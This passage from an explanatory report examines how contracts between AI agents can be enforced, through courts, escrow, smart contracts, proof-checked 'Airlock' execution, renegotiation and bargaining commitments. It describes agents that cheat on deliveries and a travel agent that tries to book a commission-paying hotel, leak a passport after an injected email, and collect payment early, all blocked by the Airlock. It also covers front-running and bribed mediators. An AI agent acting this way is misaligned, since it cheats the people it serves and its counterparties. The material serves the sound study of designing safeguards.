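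A country that doesn't adopt Article 8 would apply its existing rules about mistakes. Those rules often depend on what a party knew or intended, which is hard to establish if only its software took part. UNCITRAL considered adding guidance based on how the firm had designed and deployed the system, but left the question to judges. Under Article 10, however, a firm can't excuse a breach by pointing out that it used an automated system.

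### Proving the terms and collecting the money

A judge also needs to know what the agents agreed. In *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce*, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) lists four questions that disputes over agents' deals raise: who was behind an action, on whose behalf they acted, what terms they agreed to, and how far the agent's authority went. A signed mandate helps establish the agent's authority, but it may not cover defective parts or which country's law applies.

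The American Arbitration Association (AAA) and the company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol in June 2026 to record such terms (Cejvan, 2026, *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*). The AAA's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* describes the protocol's purpose as making legal terms easy to find, possible to verify and connected to the agents' transactions. Before the launch, the protocol's site listed what payment and shopping protocols leave to others. AP2, for example, handles the checkout and the agent's permission to pay, but not disputes or the enforcement of terms. The new protocol's fourth level, "Integrated", connects to dispute resolution and escrow.

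Businesses can also settle some of these questions in their own contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for this purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (2026), though the European Law Institute had not adopted their May 2026 draft.

Clear terms make a dispute cheaper to resolve, but someone must still decide it. In arbitration, the parties agree to accept the decision of a private judge. If the loser refuses to pay, the winner may have to ask a court to collect the money.

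Legal cost is the main obstacle to enforcing small trades in court. A buyer won't sue to win 100 if suing would cost it 120 that it can't recover, and a supplier that knows this has no penalty to fear. The same is true of a supplier with no assets, because it has nothing to pay a penalty with.

### Why a penalty may not change what the agent does

Damages fall on the supplier's firm, but the agent decides whether to deliver. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) point out in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that an AI agent is not generally a legal person that must answer for a breach. Even if it were, a legal duty alone would not give it a reason to care. An agent told to maximise its profit on each trade may compare 60 with 20 and ignore a lawsuit that its firm might lose a year later.

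A penalty can still work by giving the firm a reason to choose a more reliable agent. Suppose the firm's agent keeps the money without delivering in 5% of trades. Without a penalty, the firm earns an average of 22 per trade, compared with 20 if its agent always delivered, so it has no reason to fix the problem. If the firm must pay 100 in damages for each breach, its average falls to 17. It would then pay up to 3 per trade for an agent that always delivers. It could instead instruct its current agent not to break contracts, which greatly reduced breaches in Sajja and colleagues' tests.

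However, the firm has to know about the breaches, and the change comes too late for the buyer whose trade revealed the problem. Ciliberto and colleagues add that compensation can't undo every harm. For example, no payment can make a client's passport private again after an agent leaks it.

### Deposits, escrow and the quality of the parts

With a deposit, the buyer doesn't have to sue or worry that the supplier will run out of money. But the supplier has to tie up more than 40, its gain from breach, to earn a profit of 20. If it uses one deposit of 50 to cover ten orders at once, it can gain 400 by cheating on all ten and lose only the 50.

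Escrow, in which a neutral holder keeps the buyer's 60, requires no money from the supplier and removes the gain from sending nothing. But the supplier could still send a box of junk, which we suppose costs 10 to make and ship, compared with 40 for a good batch. If the holder pays as soon as a box arrives, the supplier earns 50 by sending junk and 20 by sending good parts. Its gain from breach is then 30, compared with 40 without escrow.

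If the holder instead waited for the buyer's approval, the buyer could keep good parts and refuse to approve payment, leaving the supplier with a loss of 40. The buyer could also demand a discount, which the supplier might accept because part of the 60 is better than nothing. This is the hold-up problem again, with the supplier now in the weak position.

One solution is to release the money after a few days unless the buyer complains, and to send complaints to an arbiter. Suppose the arbiter is right three times in four, and a buyer that wins gets its 60 back and keeps whatever it received. A buyer with good parts would then gain an average of 15 by complaining falsely. Charging the losing side a fee of 20 removes this gain, because the buyer would pay an average of 15 in fees. A buyer that received junk would still gain an average of 40 by complaining, and a supplier that sent junk would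 lose an average of 10. Even an unreliable arbiter can therefore protect both sides in this example, if it takes no bribes.

*ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes a standard procedure for disputes between agents. Its premise is that valid cryptographic proof of a transaction doesn't show that a party has fulfilled the contract. The proposal is one author's draft, and no standards body has approved it.

### Smart contracts and the people who run them

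A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain, can replace the holder of the money. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single operator can secretly change it. The program releases the 60 when its conditions are met, but it still needs an oracle or an arbiter to report on the parts. Under the UNCITRAL model law, a contract is not invalid just because its terms are in code, but UNCITRAL notes that the code often only carries out a contract whose terms are written elsewhere.

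Many computers share the record, but at any moment one operator, called a block producer, chooses which instructions to add next and in what order. Sun and colleagues describe how a block producer can profit from this control. Suppose the supplier offers its last batch for 50, and the buyer agent submits an order to buy a batch for up to 60. The block producer sees the order before it takes effect, buys the batch for 50 and resells it to the buyer for 60. This is called front-running. The buyer pays 10 more than the supplier asked, even though every smart contract works as written.

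Auctions have a similar weakness. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. An auctioneer that can see all the bids can add a fake one just below the highest, so the winner pays nearly its full bid.

Sun and colleagues also consider an agent that floods the network so that other agents' commitments never reach the mediator. In another of their examples, a mediator sends random signals to two cars at a crossing. A car earns 4.3 on average if the signals are fair and 7 if it always gets the best signal, so its owner could gain by paying the mediator 2 each time for the best signal. The other car's owner would find this hard to prove, because fair signals also sometimes produce a run of bad luck.

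Cryptography can prevent some of these attacks. For example, an agent can publish a hash of its bid and reveal the bid only after bidding has closed. The auctioneer then can't see the highest bid in time to place a fake one below it. But an agent that regrets its bid could refuse to reveal it, so bidders may also need to pay a deposit.

### Actions that need a proof

Smart contracts control money on a blockchain, but agents also send emails, make bookings and handle documents. Ciliberto and colleagues designed Proof-Carrying Contracts to control these actions too. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the money and documents that the contract covers. The agent can act on the outside world only through the Airlock. Both parties use remote attestation to check that the Airlock is running the agreed software.

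In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, which may favour the agency's interests. The contract contains:

- **Clauses that must hold at every moment:** the agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees. It may send the passport only to the consulate and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
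- **A goal:** the family has confirmed bookings for all three nights and a visa.
- **Payment:** the Airlock holds €300 in escrow. The agency receives it when the agent proves that it has reached the goal. The family gets it back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.
- **An expert:** a language model rates hotels from photos and reviews, using a prompt that both parties agreed on. Its verdict counts as the truth under the contract.

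Every action then goes through four steps:

1. The agent chooses an action and writes a mathematical proof that the action can't break any clause.
2. The Airlock works out for itself exactly what the proof has to show. It uses the clauses, the information visible to the agent and a model of everything the action might cause.
3. A small program checks each step of the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent receives an error message and can try again.

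In mathematical terms, let *s* be the situation before the action and *s′* any situation during or after it. The model D(i, s, s′) specifies which situations *s′* can result from an action with input *i*, and C(s′) means that all the clauses hold. The agent must prove that

for every s′, if D(i, s, s′) then C(s′).

The proof must cover every situation *s* consistent with what the agent can see, including changes that may occur while the Airlock checks the proof. It must also show that the model allows at least one result. Otherwise, an action that the model didn't cover would pass automatically, because a statement about every possible result is true if there are no results.

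For example, if the agent has already committed €900, it can prove that a booking capped at €1,100 is safe, but it can't prove this for one capped at €1,200. The contract doesn't need a separate limit for each night, so the agent can decide how to divide the budget.

The paper describes an agent that tries to break the rules. It first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The expert then rates the hotel 5. When the agent asks again, it gets the same rating because the Airlock has stored the first one. It then books a different hotel, rated 8. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to an unknown address, and the Airlock blocks the attempt. The agent also tries and fails to collect the €300 before the visa arrives. Once the family has the visa and all three bookings, the agent proves this, and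 the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family for approval.

Finding the proofs may be difficult, but the Airlock only has to check them, which is much easier. It doesn't need to determine whether the agent is dishonest or has been tricked.

### What Proof-Carrying Contracts guarantee

Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent does. The Airlock pays the agency only if the agent has reached the goal, and ends the contract early only if one of the agreed reasons applies. If the contract has a deadline, the Airlock starts either the payment or the termination procedure by then.

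These guarantees hold even if the agent is dishonest, but they depend on seven assumptions. The table gives an example of how each assumption could fail in the travel contract.

| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets the agent "prove" that a rating of 5 is at least 7 |
| The models include everything an action can cause | The booking tool books a room twice, which its model doesn't allow for |
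| The contract starts within its clauses, and the Airlock's own actions keep it there | The Airlock starts the contract with more than €2,000 already committed |
| The Airlock works as designed | An attacker changes the passport's recipient after the proof check |
| The records match the real world | A hotel charges a fee that never appears in the records |
| The clauses express what the parties want | The family forgot to rule out hotels far from the city |
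| The agent can't act outside the Airlock | The agent has another copy of the passport |

Ciliberto and colleagues propose recording who is responsible for each assumption. If a hotel charges a hidden fee, the family could then turn to whoever vouched for the booking tool. Legal liability is therefore still necessary under controlled execution, but some of it shifts from the agent's conduct to the reliability of the system.

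The expert is another weak point. A hotel could post fake reviews to raise its rating, and the Airlock would accept the result. The guarantees also don't ensure that the job gets done, because the agent may fail to find a proof even for a harmless action, and a bank may fail to complete a payment the Airlock has started.

The paper covers one agent under one contract. In the parts trade, an Airlock could hold the buyer's 60 and the supplier's access to the warehouse system, so the supplier agent could not take the money and cancel the shipment. But a supplier may have promised the same stock to several buyers under separate contracts. Each contract would need to account for what the supplier's agents could do under the others.

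### When agents lie about their limits

Enforcement can't make agents reveal what a deal is worth to them. Suppose a buyer agent and a seller agent submit their price limits to a program. If the buyer's highest price is at least as high as the seller's lowest, the program sets the price midway between them. It also controls the money and the goods, so neither side can back out. If the buyer will pay up to 1,000 and the seller will accept 910 or more, honest reports give a price of 955. If the seller reports 960 instead, the price rises to 980.

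The seller has not broken a promise, and the program has applied its rule correctly. The buyer can lie too. If it reports 950 while the seller reports 960, the program finds no deal, and the two agents lose a surplus of 90.

In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no pricing rule can fully solve this problem. No rule can ensure that every worthwhile deal happens if both sides join voluntarily, report whatever benefits them most and receive no outside subsidy. The theorem applies when each side's limit is private and independent of the other's, and it is uncertain whether a worthwhile deal exists.

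For example, suppose each limit is equally likely to be any amount from 800 to 1,200. The midpoint rule has an equilibrium in which the agents trade only if the buyer's limit is at least 100 above the seller's. A buyer with a limit of 1,000 reports about 967, and a seller with a limit of 910 reports about 973, so they don't trade, although both could gain. On average, this equilibrium captures about 84% of the possible surplus, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rule can do better in this case. A fixed price of 1,000 would remove any reason to lie but capture only 75%.

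Inspecting the agents doesn't solve the problem either. The program could use remote attestation to confirm that the seller agent reported the limit in its instructions. But as Sun and colleagues note, people may misreport information to their own agents. The seller's firm could write 960 in the instructions, and its agent would honestly report that limit.

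## Gaps in the terms, renegotiation and the loss of informal trust

Courts, escrow and controlled execution can hold a supplier agent to the terms it accepted. But if a flood triples the supplier's costs, a contract that simply requires delivery can force it to make parts that cost more than they are worth.

### Why contracts have gaps

An incomplete contract does not specify what must happen in every situation that can arise. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably didn't mean to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas, even though the agreement looks complete.

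Nobody can foresee everything, and writing a term for each remote possibility may cost more than it saves. Courts also can't check every event. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, consider parties that can't describe the possible situations precisely enough for a court to verify later which one occurred. Such parties can partly make up for this by agreeing in advance on how to revise the terms.

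Some gaps are deliberate. The parties may leave a term open because they expect to know more later, or one of them may be hiding information. A supplier that expects a strike might not ask for a strike clause, because the request would reveal the risk.

Parties may even have good reason to leave out a term that a court could easily enforce. If a buyer can prove lateness but not poor quality, a large fine for lateness gives the supplier a reason to rush the work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite Holmström and Milgrom's example of a school that pays teachers a fixed salary. If pay depended on test scores, teachers would spend more time on test preparation and less on skills that are harder to measure.

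Law and custom fill many of the gaps in contracts between people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a human worker whose job is to carry boxes across a room. A vase then appears in the way. The robot's reward depends only on the boxes, so it ignores the vase and knocks it over. The worker walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases, because she could lose money, her job or her reputation if she broke it. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms.

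A language model may correctly infer an implied term, such as an exception for hurricanes, because its training data describes many similar situations. A program that pays out a deposit automatically applies only its written rule. If that rule is to pay the buyer whenever no parts arrive by Friday, the program will pay even if a hurricane prevented the delivery.

### Paying to leave

A contract can allow for events that nobody foresaw by setting a price for leaving it. Suppose the buyer agent has paid 60, and the supplier's cost then changes from 40 to some other amount *c* before it makes the batch. The supplier may leave if it refunds the 60 and pays a further *d*. It earns 60 − c by delivering and loses *d* by leaving, so it leaves when

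c > 60 + d.

The batch is worth 100 to the buyer, so delivery leaves the two better off overall only if the supplier's cost, *c*, is below 100. If *d* is 40, the supplier leaves exactly when *c* exceeds 100, because 40 is what the buyer would have gained from the deal. The table shows the combined gain under three contracts.

| Supplier's cost | Exit payment of 10 | Exit payment of 40 | No exit |
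|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 (delivers) | 60 (delivers) | 60 (delivers) |
| 80 | 0 (leaves) | 20 (delivers) | 20 (delivers) |
| 130 | 0 (leaves) | 0 (leaves) | −30 (delivers) |

With an exit payment of 10, the supplier leaves whenever its cost exceeds 70, which is too often. At a cost of 80, for example, it pays 10 to avoid a loss of 20, although delivery would have created a surplus of 20. With no exit option, it delivers even at a cost of 130, losing 70 while the buyer gains 40, for a net loss of 30.

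The refund and an exit payment of 40 together equal the court damages of 100 in the earlier example, so they deter theft too.

But only the buyer knows what the batch is worth to it. If it claims a value of 150, the exit payment rises to 90, and the supplier again delivers at a cost of 130. Even when the payment is accurate, the buyer gets its 40 whether or not the parts arrive, so it has no reason to arrange a second source. The buyer must also be able to collect the money. Escrow covers the refund, but the other 40 must come from a deposit or from a supplier that a court can reach.

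### Waiting for the other side to leave first

In *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, Sandholm and Lesser (2001) designed contracts for automated negotiators. Each contract sets a price and a separate penalty for each side. Either side can leave by paying its penalty to the other, without giving a reason.

They saw three problems with replacing exit payments with a contract that lists what to do in each event. The agent's principal may not know all the possible events, or may find it too laborious to program them. The list also grows very quickly, because the value of one contract can depend on combinations of events and on the agent's other contracts. And if only one side can observe an event, that side may lie about it. With an exit payment, each agent decides for itself whether to leave. This could suit language models, which seldom added clauses for bad weeks in ContractSim.

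In one of Sandholm and Lesser's examples, a buyer and a supplier must decide whether to sign a contract before they know what others will offer them. The buyer's best price elsewhere is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the supplier's best offer from another customer anything from 0 to 110. If they wait, the buyer can expect to pay 50 on average and the supplier to earn 55. No fully binding contract is possible, because the buyer won't promise more than 50 and the supplier won't accept less than 55.

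But both can gain from a contract at 52.50 that lets the buyer leave by paying 26.25 and the supplier by paying 30. The buyer's expected cost falls to about 44.94, and the supplier's expected income rises to about 59.81. Each has the security of the contract but can still take an unusually good offer.

However, an agent that wants to leave the agreement may do better to wait for the other side to leave first. The agent is then released without paying its own penalty, and it collects the other side's. In this example, the two sides decide at the same time, and both pay if both leave.

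Suppose the buyer finds a price of 23 elsewhere. With the penalty, leaving would cost it 49.25, which is less than 52.50. But the supplier has an 18% chance of leaving and paying the buyer 30. The buyer's expected cost is therefore about 43.9 if it leaves and 41.8 if it stays, so it stays. A supplier with an outside offer of 88 stays for the same reason. The two then keep a contract that both would like to end, and forgo a combined gain of 65.

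A buyer that ignored the supplier's possible exit would leave at any price below 26.25, and a supplier that ignored the buyer's would leave at any offer above 82.50. In equilibrium, the thresholds are 20.50 for the buyer and 90.24 for the supplier. The range in which agents wait is small enough here that the contract still benefits both sides.

Sandholm and Lesser proved that the option to leave never has to make a contract worse if there is a limit on how good outside offers can be. The parties can set the penalties for leaving so high that neither leaves, which has the same effect as a fully binding contract. Sandholm and Lesser also found that exit options can improve on any fully binding contract if one side has some chance of an offer better than the other side's average alternative. The analysis assumes that both agents know how likely each offer is, and that the value of the deal changes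 independently for each of them. A flood that raised costs for every supplier in a region would violate the second assumption.

If one agent must decide first, the other no longer has a reason to wait, but the first becomes even more reluctant to leave. Without a trusted third party, each will want to go second, so Sandholm and Lesser suggest that both encrypt their decisions, exchange them, and only then reveal the keys.

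When agents have many contracts, one agent's exit may give another a reason to leave a different contract, and two agents could repeatedly cancel and re-sign the same deal. Sandholm and Lesser propose penalties for leaving that rise over time.

### Changing the terms together

Agents that can still talk to each other may not need an exit clause. Suppose the supplier's cost rises to 130 under a contract with no exit. The supplier would lose 70 by delivering, and the buyer would gain 40. If the supplier instead refunds the 60 and pays the buyer anything between 40 and 70 to cancel the deal, both do better.

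Renegotiation can also save a deal when the exit payment is too low. If the supplier's cost is 80 and the exit payment is 10, the supplier would leave. The buyer would then get 10, compared with 40 if the parts arrived at the old price, so it would pay up to 30 more for delivery, and the supplier needs only 10 more. The agents can therefore reach the outcome with the largest total under either contract, but the original terms affect how they divide it, because those terms determine what each side gets if the talks fail. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make this point about renegotiation in general.

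Renegotiation can also bring back the hold-up problem. Suppose the supplier's cost is still 40, but it claims that the cost has risen to 80 and demands another 20. If the exit payment is 10 and the buyer believes the claim, the buyer pays, because it gains 20 from delivery at the higher price and only 10 if the supplier leaves. If the exit payment is 40, the buyer can refuse, because it gains 40 whether the supplier leaves or delivers at the original price.

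Renegotiation also weakens penalties that both sides later prefer to waive. Suppose the supplier posts a deposit of 50 that goes to charity if it cheats. The prospect of losing the full deposit would normally deter it, but after a breach both agents would rather split the money than give it away. If the supplier expects to get 25 back, it earns 35 by cheating, more than the 20 it earns by delivering. A deposit that goes to the buyer is more reliable, because the buyer has no reason to return it.

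The same thing can happen when the penalty is lost business. Under grim trigger, the two together lose a gain of 60 in every round after a breach. The supplier can propose a fresh start, and the buyer gains 40 per round by agreeing. A supplier that expects the buyer to agree has nothing to lose by cheating. Tit-for-tat is more robust because the punishment gives the buyer a free batch. The buyer gains 100 from it instead of the usual 40, so it won't want to skip the punishment.

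Firms face this problem when they use debt to commit themselves. In a theory by James Brander and Tracy Lewis, a firm that borrows heavily competes more aggressively, which can make its rivals back down. But the firm and its lender may later gain by changing the loan. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (1992) finds that renegotiation can undermine the commitment if both sides have the same information, but generally doesn't if one side knows more than the other.

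A program could refuse all changes to a contract, even if both agents ask for them. That would protect the penalty, but the supplier would again have to deliver at a cost of 130.

### What happens when talks fail

Agents in a long relationship can renegotiate in every round. *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining* (Miller and Watson, 2013) presents a theory of what such agents will agree to. Each round in the model begins with bargaining, followed by the trade itself.

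*An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts* (Miller and Watson, 2023) describes a simple version of renegotiation. One party, chosen at random, proposes a plan for the rest of the relationship, and the other accepts or rejects it. The two can then pay each other before they act. A party that is more likely to propose has more bargaining power.

If the parties agree on a credible plan, they follow it. If they disagree, they use the fallback from their most recent agreement for that round and bargain again in the next. The fallback can depend on what each party did in earlier rounds, but not on who made the failed offer or what the offer was.

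This explains how a threat can survive renegotiation. The parties always agree in equilibrium, so they never carry out a wasteful fallback, but the fallback determines who has to make concessions to reach agreement. If it is bad for a supplier that has cheated, the supplier has to accept worse terms to resume trade. Miller and Watson found that good outcomes under agreement generally require the parties to do worse under disagreement than they could. In *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, a 2009 draft of the same work, they point out that such wasteful disagreement is common in practice, as when workers strike or firms lock them out.

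The 2023 paper applies the theory to an employer and a worker. An effort of *e* costs the worker e² and is worth e + e² to the employer, so together they gain *e*. No court can enforce the effort, so the employer rewards it with a bonus at the start of the next round. If the employer refuses to pay, they produce nothing that round, and the worker can demand the bonus again in the next.

The employer's bargaining power limits how large this bonus can be, which in turn limits the effort. If both outside options are 0 and the worker's share of the bargaining power is π, the model implies a maximum effort of

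e = πδ / (1 − δ).

At δ = 0.8, the worker's effort is 2 if the two parties have equal power and 1 if the worker has a quarter of it. If the worker had all the power, effort would be 4, the most that any equilibrium could sustain.

An employer can therefore lose by having too much bargaining power. Suppose the two sides produce nothing until they first agree. An employer with half the power then gets half of a total of 2 per round, or 1. Raising the employer's share of the power to three-quarters cuts the total to 1, so the employer gets only 0.75. Similarly, a firm that installs a tougher buyer agent might find that its suppliers take less care.

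Miller and Watson object to the common assumption in economics that parties in a long relationship choose the best arrangement available to them, because it gives bargaining no role. In their theory, even very patient parties can fail to reach the highest possible joint payoff. The theory requires both parties to know what their last agreement specified they should do if they later disagreed, so an agent that restarts without its records could not act as the theory requires.

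### When a better contract destroys a better arrangement

A formal contract can also undermine cooperation that the parties would have sustained without it. The no-cheating condition, g ≤ q(B + δV), assumes that a supplier earns nothing more from the buyer after a detected breach. But the two may still be able to trade under a contract that a court will enforce. If that trade is worth *W* to the supplier, it loses only the difference, and the condition becomes

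g ≤ q(B + δ(V − W)).

Suppose the buyer wants specialised parts that are worth 100 to it and whose quality no court can verify. The supplier can save its whole cost of 40 by sending worthless ones. The buyer would notice immediately but could not prove it, so *q* = 1 and *B* = 0. The two could instead use a formal contract to trade standard parts, which are less valuable but easy to test. They would split the surplus equally.

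With δ = 0.5 and no formal contract available, the supplier is honest if the buyer pays at least 80 for the specialised parts. The buyer will pay up to 100, so the informal arrangement works. If a formal contract is available, the lowest price that keeps the supplier honest rises by the amount the supplier could earn per round under that contract, and the most the buyer will pay falls by the amount the buyer could earn.

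| Surplus from the formal contract, per round | Lowest price that keeps the supplier honest | Highest price the buyer will pay | What they trade | Surplus they realise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract available | 80 | 100 | Specialised parts | 60 |
| 12 | 86 | 94 | Specialised parts | 60 |
| 24 | 92 | 88 | Standard parts | 24 |

When the surplus from the formal contract rises from 12 to 24, no price can keep the informal arrangement going. Improving the contract therefore reduces the combined gain from 60 to 24. The agents could promise never to use the contract after a breach, but both would want to break that promise once a breach had happened.

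George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy found this effect in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994). In their model, a firm promises a worker a bonus that depends on the firm's own judgement, which no court can check. The firm can also tie pay to a formal measure of performance. If the formal measure is good enough, the firm loses little by breaking its promise, so the worker no longer believes the promise. This can happen even if the informal bonus alone would have produced the best possible result.

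They also found cases in which formal and informal incentives succeed together although each would fail alone. The no-cheating condition allows for both results. A formal contract helps if it punishes the breach itself, which raises *B*, and does harm if it mainly improves the fallback after a breach, which raises *W*. If half of all quality breaches could be proved in court, a formal contract might do both.

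### What people learn from a binding contract

Experiments with people suggest that enforcement can also affect trust in ways that payoffs alone don't explain. Iris Bohnet, Bruno Frey and Steffen Huck tested this in *More Order with Less Law* (2001). One player decided whether to enter a contract, and the other then decided whether to perform it. The researchers varied the probability of legal enforcement after a breach.

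People became more trustworthy under weak enforcement and less trustworthy under moderate enforcement, while strong enforcement deterred breach directly. In the researchers' model, people facing weak enforcement enter contracts only if they expect the other side to be honest, which rewards honesty. Moderate enforcement protects them enough that they enter without that expectation, but not enough to make breach unprofitable.

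Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan compared binding and non-binding contracts in two experiments, published as *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (2002). People tended to credit a binding contract for the other side's cooperation, but were more likely to credit the other person when the contract was non-binding. As a result, less trust developed between people under binding contracts.

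AI agents may not share people's feelings about contracts, but a buyer agent that reasons well should draw a similar inference. As in the example with 20 buyers, suppose it thinks a supplier has a 10% chance of being honest and is otherwise an opportunist. If a large deposit makes both types deliver, its estimate will still be 10% after a hundred deliveries. Without the deposit, an opportunist might deliver only half the time, and four deliveries in a row would raise the buyer's estimate to 64%.

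The buyer could therefore place a few small orders without a deposit to learn more about the supplier. It would expect a small loss on the first two, because the overall chance of delivery is still below the 60% needed to break even. Without such orders, it would have no reason to trust the supplier if the deposit scheme closed.

CoopEval can't show whether AI agents behave this way, because Tewolde and colleagues tested contracts and repeated interaction separately. Researchers could test this directly by having agents trade under a contract for several rounds, removing the contract, and comparing those agents with others that never had one. The natural-language contracts in CT-Bench crowded out other trades, but apparently because agents relied too much on the contracts, not because they lost trust.

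## Commitments used to win a larger share

Schelling's house buyer got his price by binding himself to pay no more than $16,000. If the seller had bound himself to accept no less than $18,000 before hearing of this, the sale would have fallen through, even though the house was worth $20,000 to the buyer. Commitment devices can make a trade possible, but they can also prevent it if agents use them to claim more of the surplus.

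### Two agents that each demand 70

Suppose two agents have to divide 100. Each can try to commit to demanding 70, for example by handing the negotiation to a subagent that cannot accept less. The attempt may fail, perhaps because the other side persuades the principal to step in. Let *s* be the probability that a commitment holds, independently for each agent. If both commitments hold, there is no deal and each agent gets 0. If only one holds, that agent gets 70 and the other gets 30. If neither holds, the agents split the 100 equally.

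If only A tries to commit, it gets 70 with probability *s* and 50 otherwise, an average of 50 + 20s. B averages 50 − 20s. If both try, each averages

70s(1 − s) + 30s(1 − s) + 50(1 − s)² = 50(1 − s²).

The table shows A's average payoff.

| | B tries to commit | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A tries to commit | 50(1 − s²) | 50 + 20s |
| A does not | 50 − 20s | 50 |

If B doesn't try to commit, A gains 20s by trying. If B does try, A still gains by trying when 50(1 − s²) is more than 50 − 20s, which simplifies to s < 0.4. Below 0.4, the agents are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better by trying, whatever the other does, so both try and each expects 50(1 − s²), which is less than the 50 each would get if neither tried. At s = 0.3, each expects 45.5, and 9% of negotiations end without a deal.

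When s is above 0.4, deadlock becomes so likely that each agent wants to commit only if the other doesn't. At s = 0.8, an agent that commits alone averages 66 and the other averages 34. If both try to commit, each averages 18. This is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. An agent that visibly commits first can expect the other not to commit.

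If the agents have to decide at the same time, there is also an equilibrium in which each tries to commit with probability 0.4/*s*. The chance that both commitments hold is then 0.4², or 16%, whatever the value of *s*, and each agent averages 42. More reliable commitments don't help the agents here, because the agents try less often as each attempt becomes more likely to hold.

Larger demands do more damage. If each agent can commit to demanding the whole 100, then by the same calculation each does better by trying to commit at every *s* below 1. At *s* = 0.9, both agents try and each averages 9.5.

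### What economists found about incompatible demands

*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) traces formal models of this problem to Vincent Crawford's 1982 work and to later work, including a 2008 paper by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen. In the 2008 model, negotiators can attempt to commit at a small cost. If each attempt succeeds with a probability *q* below 1, repeatedly ruling out every choice that is always worse than another leaves only one outcome. In that outcome, the negotiators end in conflict with probability q², as the two agents above do when they can demand everything. If attempts never fail, three outcomes remain. One side takes the whole surplus in two of them, and the third has a high probability of conflict.

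In Crawford's model, negotiators can back down from a demand at a cost, and each side knows its own cost but not the other's. According to the summary in Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), disagreement can occur, and if a high cost of backing down is unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance of it. Agents may therefore deadlock even when they can usually undo their commitments at little cost. Chlaß and Miettinen contrast this with models in which both sides know the costs and choose whether to back down. In those models, the outcome is efficient, and commitments typically affect only how the two sides divide the surplus.

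*Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models commitments that lapse at random, after which a negotiator can make a new one. The two sides start out committed to incompatible offers and agree once one of the commitments lapses. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse faster.

People are less aggressive than these models predict. In Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, a proposer and a responder divided 12 euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. When only the responder could commit to a minimum beforehand, a purely selfish responder should have demanded 10 euros. Most responders demanded about half or slightly more. When both players could commit at the same time, they kept even closer to an equal split. In later rounds, players under both sets of rules realised almost the whole surplus and did better than players who could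 not commit.

Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain these results. An agent told only to maximise its payoff might have neither motive, but it might still choose an equal split because it expects the other side to do so.

### A reputation for stubbornness

An agent can also gain without a commitment device if the other side fears it will never back down. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) studies bargainers who each have a small chance of being an irrational type that never changes its demand. An ordinary bargainer can imitate this type, and if both do, they hold out until one concedes.

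Suppose the agents demand shares a₁ and a₂ that add up to more than 1. Agent *j* can concede now and get 1 − aᵢ, which is what agent *i*'s demand leaves it. Waiting costs it rⱼ(1 − aᵢ) per unit of time, where rⱼ is the rate at which it discounts later payoffs. But if *i* concedes first, *j* gets aⱼ, which is a₁ + a₂ − 1 more than it would get by conceding. In equilibrium, *j* must be indifferent between the two. If it preferred to concede, it would do so at once, and if it was sure to go on waiting, *i* would gain nothing by holding out. Agent *i* therefore concedes at the rate

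rⱼ(1 − aᵢ) / (a₁ + a₂ − 1).

If both agents demand 0.6 of the surplus and discount at 0.1 per day, each concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.2 per day, which is about an 18% chance on any given day. One of them gives in after 2.5 days on average. Each expects only 0.4, which it could have had by conceding immediately, so delay destroys a fifth of the surplus on average.

Most of this loss comes from ordinary agents that hold out because the other side can't tell them apart from stubborn ones. Stubborn agents cause very little of it directly. If they make up 1% of each side, two of them meet and deadlock forever in only one of every 10,000 negotiations. The longer an agent holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn, and after about 23 days no ordinary agent is still holding out.

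A greedier demand can weaken an agent. If A demands 0.7 while B still demands 0.6, B's reputation for stubbornness grows faster than A's. In equilibrium, both reputations must reach certainty at the same moment, so A must sometimes concede at the start to make up the difference. With 1% of agents stubborn, A concedes immediately 68% of the time. A still averages 0.4, while B's average rises to about 0.5.

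Abreu and Gul proved that delay disappears as irrational types, who never lower their demands, become very rare. In that case, if bargainers can imitate many different stubborn demands, each one's share is inversely proportional to its discount rate. Two equally patient agents get half each, and an agent that discounts half as fast as the other gets two-thirds. A supplier that can wait all month therefore has an advantage over a buyer whose factory is about to run out of parts.

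Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, ran laboratory experiments based on Abreu and Gul's model and found that some subjects imitated stubborn types, broadly as the theory predicts.

### How stubbornness can settle the price

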